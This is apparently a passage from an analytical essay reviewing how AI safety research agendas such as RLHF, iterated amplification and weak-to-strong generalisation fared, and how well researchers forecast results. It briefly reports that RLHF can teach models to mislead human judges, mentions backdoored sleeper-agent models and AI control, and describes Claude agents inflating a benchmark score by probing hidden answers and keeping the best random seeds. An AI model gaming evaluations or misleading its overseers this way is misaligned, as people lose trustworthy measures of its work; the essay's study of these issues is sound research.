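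By 2020 the language models were better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to Reddit posts, with people choosing the better of two summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended it to the wide range of written requests that OpenAI's users made. People preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of RLHF, because nobody had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, and InstructGPT had also learned from answers written by people. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the main way of aligning current models.

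### Did adoption make AI safer?

RLHF reached much of its 2017 goal and spread far beyond its founders. In early 2023, Christiano discussed whether it had also reduced the risk from AI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine-learning researchers he talked to had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong if it worked. He had developed RLHF partly to get people working on those problems. Debate and similar proposals also need a way to learn from expensive feedback, so nobody could try them properly until RLHF, the simpler method, worked. But he warned against assuming that every improvement to RLHF is progress on alignment.

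One commenter argued that RLHF had done harm by making AI commercially attractive. The commenter believed that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano replied that the convenient chat interface mattered more, and that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

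The best available comparison was between two OpenAI models from 2022. One was trained on outputs that people rated highly, and the other with RLHF in the narrower sense, using a reward model. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. Other commenters pointed out that the models' training data might also have differed, so the comparison was inconclusive.

The disagreement narrowed when Christiano and the commenter put numbers on it. The commenter estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make the extra $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, highly capable AI would have arrived one to four weeks later.

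They still disagreed about what would have happened if safety researchers had left RLHF alone. If others would soon have developed it anyway, the safety researchers deserve little blame for the investment and little credit for the benefits. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters. That is true of both the benefits and the harm, so it doesn't show which was larger.

RLHF therefore paid off by the standard its founders set in 2017. On a generous reading, it also meets the standard of outside adoption, since developers use it to train models to refuse dangerous requests, but meeting either standard doesn't show that the world is safer.

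The predicted trouble with tasks that people can't judge has also appeared. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. Researchers in 2026 are still working on ways to supplement or replace the human judge, as in Google DeepMind's experiments with debate. They treat RLHF as useful but not sufficient once a model's work becomes too hard to check.

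### Amplification, with an algorithm in place of the person

Christiano had been interested in that harder problem from the start. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks too big for one person to do or judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. The person splits the question into parts and gives each to a copy of an AI assistant. One copy might estimate construction costs while another works out which neighbourhoods would get better service. The person then combines the answers.

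If the person and several copies of the assistant together do even slightly better than one copy alone, their answers can serve as training data. The assistant learns to give the combined answer directly, the person uses several copies of the improved assistant, and the process repeats. Ideally, the assistant eventually approximates the work of a very large team of copies of the person. Unlike in debate, the copies of the assistant don't argue for opposing sides.

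The experiments used five algorithmic puzzles. In one, a fixed shuffle moves each of 64 cards to a new position, and the question is where a given card will be after, for example, 40 shuffles. The solution is to ask where it will be after 20, and then where a card starting from that position will be after 20 more. At first the assistant can handle only one or two shuffles. Once it has learned those, its answers can be combined to solve four, then eight, and so on.

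The assistant learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split up a question for each puzzle, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

But the demonstrations came from a hand-written algorithm, because the researchers had chosen puzzles with a known way to split them up. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They thought people probably could, since organisations often outperform individuals. At the end of 2018, a careful reader would have concluded that the training loop was stable, but would have had no experimental evidence that people could decompose such tasks, which everything else depended on.

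### Ought's film reviews

Ought (2018), a nonprofit, was already preparing to test that assumption with people. It called the general idea factored cognition: splitting a hard question into small pieces for workers who don't know the wider context. By late 2019 Ought had switched to a somewhat easier problem, in which the workers only had to evaluate what an expert had written (*What we do and why*, 2019). More than 60 participants were by then spending a combined total of over 150 hours a week on its experiments.

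Ought (2020) reported an experiment on Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut the argument. Each judge saw only one step, and the system accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely enough.

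The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the main claim performed at chance, with 55% accuracy after tuning. Adding quotations raised accuracy to 65%, and also adding the smaller claims raised it to 69%. With the fullest arguments, the system wrongly accepted only 1 of the 25 false claims, but it recognised 10 of the 24 true ones.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data. Under another reasonable rule, accuracy with the same arguments was 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about a single step. Ought also could not tell whether adding the smaller claims had helped, which was the result that mattered most for amplification.

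Some of the mistakes show why splitting up a question is hard. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. It looked plausible because the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats" in the supporting quotations. The reviewer meant immature adults, and mentioned that one had finished college, but the evidence was scattered through the review, so no short quotation could correct the judge. Ought thought that larger arguments and written rebuttals would help, but it had not tried either. If it was right, this was an execution failure.

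Ought didn't report a larger test. It moved on to forecasting and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. Ought described Elicit as an application of factored cognition, so it hadn't dropped the idea, but a useful literature search is weak evidence that people can supervise an AI more capable than themselves. One reader observed that Ought had always chosen experiments whose success would support a safety argument, rather than ones whose failure would count against factored cognition. This made it easy for Ought to leave open the question of whether factored cognition works.

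Other parts of the agenda lasted longer. In *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning*, a language model splits a question and answers each part in a separate context, much as Ought's participants did. Burns and colleagues list two descendants among current scalable oversight methods, which are having models break problems into simpler parts and having them criticise each other's work so that a person has less to check. William Saunders, one of the researchers on the film-review experiment, later worked on AI critiques at OpenAI.

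The repeated loop, in which each improved assistant helps to train the next, mostly disappeared. Iterated amplification has therefore stalled on its original goal, although it left behind useful ideas. Its first experiments showed no sign of this because they used an algorithm in place of the person. Ought's results in January 2020 were a warning sign, but they were too noisy to show whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small.

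### A weak teacher and a strong student

Amplification is meant to make the supervisor stronger, whereas weak-to-strong generalisation leaves the supervisor weak and relies on the student model to outperform it. A strong model may already be able to do a task well, in which case imperfect labels might be enough to show it which task people want.

Burns and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in December 2023. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels and compared it with the same large model trained on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

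(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's best score − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75%, and the strong model 80% when trained on correct answers, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap. A student that copied all its teacher's mistakes would recover none of it. The students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts.

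| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Best simple improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, up from about 25%, for the weakest teacher and strongest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, and sometimes above 40% when the models were close in size | Clear gains from training a series of gradually larger models |
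| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | A further 10 to 20 points from extra training on the same conversations |

The large gain on language questions came from rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. This works if the student's confident answers are usually right. The same reward made results worse on some datasets, and no method worked well on all three tasks.

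The trend with size was as important as the averages. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less on chess puzzles, so stronger models would not necessarily make the problem easier. The results were worst for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how developers align models.

Burns and colleagues also explained why their test might be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may imitate human mistakes more readily than a large model imitates a small one, as the human simulator does in ARC's vault problem. The models in the test had also been trained on plenty of human work at the level they were supposed to reach, whereas a superhuman model would have no such examples to learn from. A careful reader in December 2023 would have expected quick progress on the measure, continued difficulty with preferences,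 and little evidence about superhuman models.

That reader could not have predicted what happened to the authors' team, OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI had announced the team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It closed the team in May 2024, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. These events show how fragile the funding was, but they aren't evidence of whether the research was working.

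### Better scores, and a failed transfer

Research continued elsewhere. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds, through theoretical analysis, that the main limits come from the weak teacher and from what the training rewards. The teacher has to generalise well, and its confidence has to match its accuracy. Too much training leads the student to copy the teacher's errors. This is discouraging for the intended use, in which people would supervise models on the subjects they understand least. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) improved results by combining several weak teachers. The choice of teacher was still a research topic in November 2026, when *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) appeared.

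The most striking scores came from AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days on a set of chat preferences, tuning four existing methods, one of which trained the student to write critiques that help the teacher. Their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97.

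The human result fits the prediction that preferences would remain difficult, although the models and data differed from OpenAI's. The agents' result is harder to interpret because they could check their score as often as they liked. They tried many random starting points and kept the best. They also worked out some hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score went up. The 0.97 therefore probably overstates how good their methods were.

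Tests on new data are more reliable. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected they had not drawn out the model's own judgements well enough, which would be an execution failure, but they had not yet tested this explanation.

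The measure has spread further than any of the training methods. *Alignment is not solved* argues that a clear score makes this kind of research suitable for automation, and lists scalable oversight among the other areas that can use the same score. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* extends the approach to benchmarks for problems such as deception and flattery, with Claude training the models.

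As of November 2026, weak-to-strong generalisation had neither reached its goal nor stalled. Its scores on small models had improved greatly, but the one reported attempt to use it in production had failed. Two of the original authors, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, also worked on the Anthropic study, so a success there would have been only partly independent of the original group.

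## Which early signals matched the later outcomes

Eight agendas are enough to test some common beliefs about early signals, but not to prove any. An outsider could have checked six candidate signals: whether a pilot met its own target, whether the method beat a strong simple baseline, whether anyone had published a structural objection, whether results improved with larger models, whether outside groups took up the method quickly, and whether attention and staff grew.

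Most of the table uses only evidence from before the date in the first column. Uptake covers roughly the first year and a half after an agenda's first results, since other groups need time to react. The staff figures are estimates of full-time workers from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, so for most agendas they come years after the pilot.

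| Agenda and cut-off | Met its own target | Beat a strong simple baseline | Structural objection in print | Better with larger models | Quick outside uptake | Staff in 2024, then 2025 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, September 2022 | No | Mixed | Yes | Not tested | No | 1–10 (latent version), then no entry | Goal not reached; Anthropic built related filters |
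| Debate, December 2020 | On toy images | Not tested | Yes | Not tested | Little | No estimate | Goal not reached; still advancing |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, February 2022 | No | No experiments | Yes | No experiments | Of the question | 1–10, then 1–10 (ARC's theory work) | Stalled on the original goal |
| Sparse autoencoders, May 2024 | Yes, for readability | Not tested | Yes | Partly | Yes | 10–50, then 50–100 | Stalled on a full inventory; a working research tool |
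| Model organisms, June 2024 | Yes, for first demonstrations | Does not apply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not counted separately | Some goals reached; no known outside safety decisions |
| RLHF, December 2017 | Mostly | Nearly matched one | Only a warning sign | Not tested | Little | Over 1,000, then over 500 (with related methods) | Paid off |
| Iterated amplification, December 2018 | Yes, on puzzles | Nearly matched one | Only a known gap | Not tested | One nonprofit | No entry | Stalled; parts survive |
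| Weak-to-strong generalisation, December 2023 | Partly | On some tasks | Yes, from its authors | Mixed | Yes | 10–50, then 2–20 | Goal not reached; still advancing |

Several entries are judgement calls. Redwood and ARC announced demanding standards in advance, but for most of the others the "target" is the aim of the first paper, which is easier to meet.

### Targets and baselines

Meeting an early target was, on its own, a poor predictor of whether an agenda would pay off. Iterated amplification solved all five of its puzzles and then stalled. SAEs produced the readable units their developers had hoped for, but work on the inventory of those units then stalled. Redwood missed its target, yet Anthropic later built a useful filter from similar parts.

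Much of the difference in results came from how hard the targets were. Redwood wanted almost no failures against adversaries who could write anything, while Christiano and colleagues had chosen puzzles with a known way to split them up. A funder who compared the results without accounting for this would have preferred amplification.

A better early signal might have been whether the pilot included the part of the method that everything else depended on. The RLHF pilot did, since people judged video clips and the system learned from their choices. The amplification pilot used an algorithm in place of the person. In the 2018 debate pilot, the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, and the early SAE studies included no safety task on which a simpler method could outperform an SAE. A careful reader could have seen this at the time. However, nobody proposed this test before the outcomes were known,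 and RLHF is the only clear success, so almost anything peculiar to RLHF would now look like a predictor.

The table gives little support to the view, common among critics, that a missing baseline is a warning that an agenda will stall. SAEs and debate both lacked a strong baseline at the pilot stage, but SAEs stalled on their main goal while debate kept advancing. RLHF and amplification had the most demanding comparisons, against systems trained on the true reward or the correct answers. Both nearly matched those systems, but RLHF paid off and amplification stalled.

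A missing baseline did signal that the reported advantage would shrink. It shrank for Redwood's rewriting tool and for debate, and SAE probes mostly performed worse than linear probes. The missing baselines were visible when the first results came out, and in Redwood's case a reader pointed one out. It was much harder to predict how far the advantage would shrink, even for the DeepMind team that tested SAEs. These examples may overstate the pattern, because a follow-up that confirms an advantage attracts less notice than one that removes it.

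### Which objections lasted

Six of the eight agendas had a structural objection in print by the cut-off, so the existence of an objection can't separate the agendas that did well from those that didn't. The content of the objections was more useful, because it usually pointed to where trouble later arose.

None of the six objections has been resolved. Debate theorists have come closest to answering the objection to their work, but only for stable arguments. ARC turned to a different question. Anthropic's filters avoid Redwood's problem of hidden triggers without solving it. The objections to SAEs, model organisms and weak-to-strong methods are still open.

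Structural objections have generally lasted, unlike objections about cost or ability. The RLHF pilot addressed the concern that human judgements were too expensive to train on, and better models later allowed AIs to debate in words.

A reader can therefore ask whether a bigger budget or a more capable model would remove a given objection. This is easier to answer now than it was before 2017, when most of the researchers Christiano talked to would have wrongly counted the cost of human feedback among the objections that would remain.

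In these eight cases, theoretical arguments were better than early experiments at finding the weak point. By contrast, when *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, one of the most common themes in their answers about the field's mistakes was too much reliance on theoretical argument. In the eight cases, theoretical arguments were much worse at predicting whether people would use a method, because people can use it for something less than its original goal. Model organisms, for example, spread even though everyone knew the objection to them.

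However, people still cite the objections that lasted. A worry from 2018 that proved groundless within a year would be hard to find now, and nobody has counted such worries.

### Larger models

Improvement with size is appealing evidence because agendas usually concern models larger than any in their pilots. Few of the eight pilots tested for it. SAEs did improve with size: the method worked on a much larger model, and bigger dictionaries found more concepts. But later tests found that lower reconstruction error brought no clear gain in detection, so the early improvement was not a good guide to performance on that task.

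*Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. This was a good reason to take the planted failure seriously, but it didn't show how often such failures arise on their own.

The trend in the weak-to-strong pilot was the most informative because it went up on language questions and down on chess puzzles. Anyone who read both results in December 2023 had good reason not to extrapolate from either.

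A weak result on weak models was poor evidence that an agenda would stall. Christiano's 2017 prototype of RLHF on language models was unpromising, but RLHF is the one agenda in the table that clearly paid off.

### Why early uptake predicts use but not safety

SAEs and model organisms both spread quickly and became ordinary research tools. By the end of 2024, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed SAE work from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, among others. The speed of early uptake matched later use in both cases, but not for RLHF, which started slowly and became the most widely used of the eight methods.

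The early signal did not predict use in safety decisions. No outside group is known to rely on sparse autoencoders or model organisms to decide whether a model is safe to release.

Whether a method spreads and whether it helps reduce risk depend on different things. A method spreads when it is easy to copy, works on models people already have, and produces results that fit in a paper. It can do so even if the agenda's argument about reducing risk is false. A company that wants to base a release decision on an auditing tool has to know how often the tool misses flaws that nobody planted. Another hundred papers in which the tool finds planted flaws would show that it is popular, and perhaps easy to use, but they would not measure how often it misses the other kind.

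Adoption can also move a method away from its original purpose. Ought's work on factored cognition ended up in a tool for searching academic papers. Outsiders quickly took up the question of eliciting latent knowledge but mostly studied an easier version of it on existing models. It therefore helps funders to check what people use a method for before counting them as users.

### Enthusiasm and staff

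The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* record how enthusiastic interviewees were about different research directions at a known date. Asked which direction would reduce existential risk the most, they favoured mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, with six votes for and two against. Black-box evaluations, which test a model only from the outside, came next with four.

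Neel Nanda put mechanistic interpretability in the "big if true" category. Evan Hubinger went further and said it was "hard to imagine succeeding without it, unless we just get lucky". He thought it was the only way to rule out deception completely. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were then the most prominent method. Within two years, Nanda's team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering.

This is only weak evidence against enthusiasm as a predictor. The votes were for a whole field rather than SAEs specifically, and "big if true" describes how much success would matter, not how likely it is. The interviewer also chose people partly for seniority, diversity of opinion and ease of contact, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older organisation with different views. Another sample of 17 might have produced four or nine votes instead of six.

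Daniel Filan, one of the people interviewed, recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. Later they expected it to resemble a language model. He was talking about forecasts of AI, not of safety research, but enthusiasm for research agendas could also follow the latest striking result.

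Staff numbers are barely a more reliable measure. SAE staffing apparently grew while the agenda stalled on its main goal. Weak-to-strong staffing apparently fell from 10–50 people to 2–20 before the agenda's best scores appeared. ARC stayed at 1–10 people while its theory programme advanced. The effort that includes RLHF seems to have shrunk from over 1,000 people to over 500.

That last figure shows how rough the estimates are. Nothing else suggests that companies cut this work in half in 2025. "Over 500" is also true of any number over 1,000, and the 2025 edition listed some related work, such as training a model's character, separately. The two weak-to-strong ranges overlap between 10 and 20, so a constant staff of 15 would fit both. The reviewers relied on public information and spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025.

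Headcounts by research category can mislead because the categories may overlap. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work on lightweight tools such as probes and steering. The main review, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, gives the same estimate and the same ten names for "other interpretability", so these may not be two separate counts. It also lists some papers under several agendas, so adding the estimates together could count some people twice. The paper lists need checking too. A reader pointed out that an early version listed three of one group's outputs under titles that did not exist, although the links led to real work. The reviewers have since corrected the entries.

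Growth in one agenda means little without a figure for the whole field to compare it with, and that figure is uncertain too. One reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) thought it probably missed dozens of organisations. Its curve also flattens in 2025, probably because the data stop in September.

These cases are consistent with the belief that enthusiasm is a weak predictor of whether an agenda reaches its goal, but the data are too coarse to establish it. They do show that a growing agenda can stall. Enthusiasm may even expose a method's failures sooner, because a popular method attracts people who test it properly. Dozens of researchers worked on SAEs and could run the missing comparisons, while no one has run a larger test of Ought's question about amplification.

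Headcounts may also become less informative. An agenda that suits automation, as weak-to-strong research did at Anthropic, could now grow quickly without hiring anyone.

### Causes that no pilot could show

These outcomes came about partly because key people changed jobs and took their agendas with them. Irving, who co-founded the debate agenda, later joined the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* counted 5 to 10 people in an effort, funded by the institute, to prove that safety methods would work given enough resources. The effort's outputs included the safety-case sketch based on debate. A reader of the 2020 objection could not have known that a government would fund work on the theory.

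Researchers who leave one agenda can go on to contribute to another. The 2024 edition lists many people who had left OpenAI, including Jacob Hilton, who went on to work on ARC's theory, and Leike, who by 2025 led a team at Anthropic and was still working on weak-to-strong generalisation. OpenAI's closure of the Superalignment team was a serious loss for that agenda, but not as complete as it looked in May 2024.

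The most striking case is Redwood, which moved from adversarial training to AI control, the study of how to get useful work from a model that may be trying to subvert its safeguards. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* put this effort at nine people, with about $6.4 million in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. A year later the list of groups working on control also included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute. Control may or may not pay off, but a funder who had given up on Redwood because of its injury classifier would have missed the team's most influential work. Funders therefore shouldn't automatically judge a team by the results of one agenda.

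Survival is a weaker sign of progress for a cheap research agenda than for an expensive one, because large experiments stop much sooner when funding ends. The same edition found $1.7 million in announced funding for ARC's theory programme, which can support a few people for years. The 2025 edition no longer collected public funding figures.

More capable models made some ideas viable and may yet do the same for others. RLHF and debate both needed language models that did not exist at the pilot stage. In 2024 the reviewers asked whether OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was "the revenge of factored cognition". It is at most a partial revival, because o1 breaks a problem into steps by itself, while Ought wanted to know whether people could supervise work by splitting it up.

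A simpler method can make a sound one unnecessary. Linear probes did this to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for detecting known concepts, and writing the start of a model's reply often revealed hidden knowledge as effectively as tools that inspect activations. This is the practical reason to insist that a pilot include existing alternatives as baselines, though it can't include methods that nobody has invented yet. For example, natural language autoencoders outperformed SAEs at one auditing task in 2026, but no comparison in May 2024 could have included them.

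### One clear success in eight

RLHF is the only one of the eight agendas in the table that clearly paid off, so even a signal found in RLHF's pilot and in no other would not be statistically significant. If a signal appeared in one of the eight pilots at random, that pilot would be RLHF's one time in eight, and researchers usually want a chance of 1 in 20 or less before they call a result significant.

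The eight cases in the table are also not fully independent, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Christiano helped found RLHF, amplification, debate and the work on latent knowledge. Shlegeris worked on both amplification and Redwood's classifier, and Leike on both RLHF and weak-to-strong generalisation. These people often published the weaknesses of their own proposals, which might be why so many of the objections appeared early and proved accurate. Agendas with less candid founders might look quite different.

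A finding deserves more trust when a clear mechanism explains it. For example, a weak baseline inflates a method's apparent advantage however many cases there are. By contrast, only the table supports a claim such as "agendas with slow uptake succeed more often", so that claim should carry almost no weight.

A better dataset would start from old lists of agendas and follow every entry forward, rather than start from the agendas people remember. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a map of the field from 2022, includes rough head counts and some start dates. One entry is shard theory, a group of about four to six people who began in spring 2022 to look for patterns in how training gives rise to values in people and AI systems. The 2024 edition of the Shallow Review listed shard theory's "descendents" and described them as a more experimental agenda.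 The 2025 edition had no separate entry for shard theory, but it listed one offshoot, gradient routing, under methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models.

Other agendas left fewer records. In 2024 between one and ten people were working on question-answer counterfactual intervals, a plan to give an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists it neither among the active agendas nor in the "Graveyard". It may have ended, changed its name or been overlooked. Anyone compiling a dataset of agendas would have to find out which, probably by asking the people involved. They would also need to include projects that never reached any list, such as those in old grant records and fellowship programmes.

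For each agenda, someone would record the signals from documents dated before a cut-off, including any written probabilities. A different person would then record the outcome at fixed times, perhaps after three years and again after six. Forgotten agendas suit this method because it is easy to find people who don't know how they ended, whereas nobody could judge the early evidence on RLHF without knowing its outcome.

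At least two people should judge each outcome, because people can disagree even about whether a famous team has ended. The 2024 edition listed only the name "OpenAI Superalignment Team" in its graveyard. A reader objected that the whole team was gone, and the reviewers replied that its agenda was continuing elsewhere. The reader was right about the team and the reviewers were right about the agenda, so the dataset should have separate columns for the team, the stated goal and use by outsiders.

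Such a study would also have to be large. Suppose that agendas with some signal pay off 30% of the time and those without it 10% of the time, a difference that would be very useful to a funder. Researchers would need about 60 agendas of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. The 2025 edition covers about 70 in total, and many are too young to have an outcome.

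## How well researchers forecast research results

People in AI safety rarely write down probabilities for research results in advance. One exception is Stephen Casper, who has long argued that interpretability tools should compete with simpler methods on practical tasks. On 5 May 2024 he made ten predictions about the contents of Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are tools that split a model's activations into readable units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out 16 days later, and Casper scored his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024).

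| Prediction | Probability | Came true? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People check by eye whether the units make sense | 99% | Yes |
| 2. Turning hand-picked units up or down changes the model's behaviour | 95% | Yes |
| 3. A hand-picked example shows a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4. Fine-tuning through the SAE beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| 5. Running a model through its SAE removes unwanted abilities | 20% | No |
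| 6. SAEs find and fix a harmful behaviour present in their training data | 25% | No |
| 7. SAEs find and fix a new flaw absent from that data | 5% | No |
| 8. High reconstruction error reveals anomalies such as jailbreaks | 15% | No |
| 9. Adversarial training alters the SAE's units directly | 10% | No |
| 10. SAEs make edits that nobody chose by looking at the units first | 5% | No |

### An accurate forecast of a disappointing paper

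The Brier score is the usual way to grade such forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Casper gave the third prediction 80% and it came true, so the gap is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. The ten squares add up to 0.2226, for a score of about 0.022. Someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25.

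Forecasting 50% for everything is a weak baseline, though. Casper had pointed out that earlier interpretability papers had done the first three things on his list. A forecaster who gave 90% to those three and 10% to everything else would have scored 0.01, which is better than Casper's score. So his score mostly shows that he knew what kind of paper Anthropic was likely to write.

*EIS XIII* also scores the paper itself. The paper earned 1 − p points for each thing it did that he had given probability p, and lost p points for each thing it didn't do. It earned 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points for the three successes and lost 1.00 for the seven failures, for a total of −0.74. The total is negative because his probabilities implied that the paper would do 3.74 of the ten things on average, and it did three.

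The forecast could be accurate and the paper still disappointing because the Brier score measures only the forecaster's accuracy, while the second measure rates the paper. Suppose a forecaster tells a farmer that each of the next seven days has a 15% chance of rain, and it stays dry all week. The forecaster gets a good Brier score, but if the days are independent, the farmer had about a two in three chance of some rain and is right to be disappointed. Similarly, Casper thought each of his last seven predictions was unlikely to come true, but together they gave about a two in three chance that Anthropic would show at least one of the results he thought would matter in practice.

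The shortfall of 0.74 is unremarkable. If Casper's probabilities were right and the predictions independent, the number of successes would typically differ from its average by about one. The total also depends heavily on one judgement. A reader asked why Anthropic's steering examples didn't count as a practical task. Casper replied that they counted towards the third prediction but not the sixth or tenth, because Anthropic had not started from a fixed list of edits and had not compared the SAE with any other method. That is a good reason, but crediting the paper with the sixth would have raised its total from −0.74 to +0.26.

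The paper also earned no credit on the list for its main achievement, getting SAEs to work on a much larger model. Another reader thought this was quite important, and noted that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests but could not do the scaling work.

### A market with 18 traders

Someone then asked on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, whether the rest of the list would follow. The market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, counted work by anyone on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet or better, until 26 May 2025. It resolved No on 2 June.

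This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it sounds. Only 18 people traded, for a total of about 2,800 units of play money. Before the market closed, when 15 people had traded, Manifold showed a 16% chance of reaching eight successes, although that would have taken five more from a list of seven hard ones. With so few traders, the price may have stayed that high only because nobody had bothered to correct it.

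The threshold also makes the result less informative, because the market would have resolved No even if researchers had achieved four of the remaining seven, which would have been an excellent year for SAEs. Its creator, "presuming this did not occur", gave traders a short time to argue otherwise. The comparisons of SAEs with linear probes and prompting published in 2025 are much better evidence of how SAEs were doing.

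### Which of two ideas will score higher?

Ten predictions by one person can't show how well researchers forecast in general. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, ran a larger test of a narrower skill. They described pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, without giving the results. The task was to predict which method had performed better on more of the benchmarks.

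Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair. The panels' majority votes were right on 22 pairs (48.9%). A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could search the literature, was right on 29 pairs (64.4%).

The difference is only seven pairs. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval is 35% to 63% for the panels and 50% to 77% for the model, so the experts may have some skill and the model's lead may be partly luck. The model's 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is better evidence of its skill, but no experts judged those.

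Wen and colleagues also report a 60% "ceiling" for the experts, based on the best person on each topic. They picked the best people using the same pairs they scored them on, so this isn't evidence of skill either. If five people guess at random on nine pairs each, the best of them will get about 69% right on average. The experts' agreement is also weak evidence of a shared view, because they agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, and five people guessing at random would do so 69% of the time.

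The experts had only written descriptions to go on, so the test doesn't show how well they would have done with pilot results. The pairs also came from published papers and always had a winner, which leaves out ideas that failed too badly to publish. To get closer to real use, Wen and colleagues tested the model on 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about one time in twelve. Still, other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each of these ideas, so even a small advantage in choosing between them could save a lot of work.

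### What the later models can predict

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that a much smaller model could learn the same skill. It picked the better idea in 77.1% of their test pairs, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

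The skill transferred less well than the headline suggests. On a test set from Wen and colleagues, the best of the small models scored 67.5%. Mule and colleagues compare this with the 51.4% GPT-4.1 scored before fine-tuning, but the fairer comparison is with the 77% it scored after fine-tuning. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, the best small model scored only 49%.

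Newer models can do some of this without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five models the code for a working solution to a machine-learning task, its score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. Across 269 changes, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in how much the score changed. The direction was probably easier to predict than for ordinary proposals, because the researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse.

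All five models underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations on average. This error would matter more in choosing research agendas than in choosing between small improvements. For small improvements, the order of the ideas matters more than the exact sizes, but the usual reason to fund a risky agenda is the chance of an unusually large effect.

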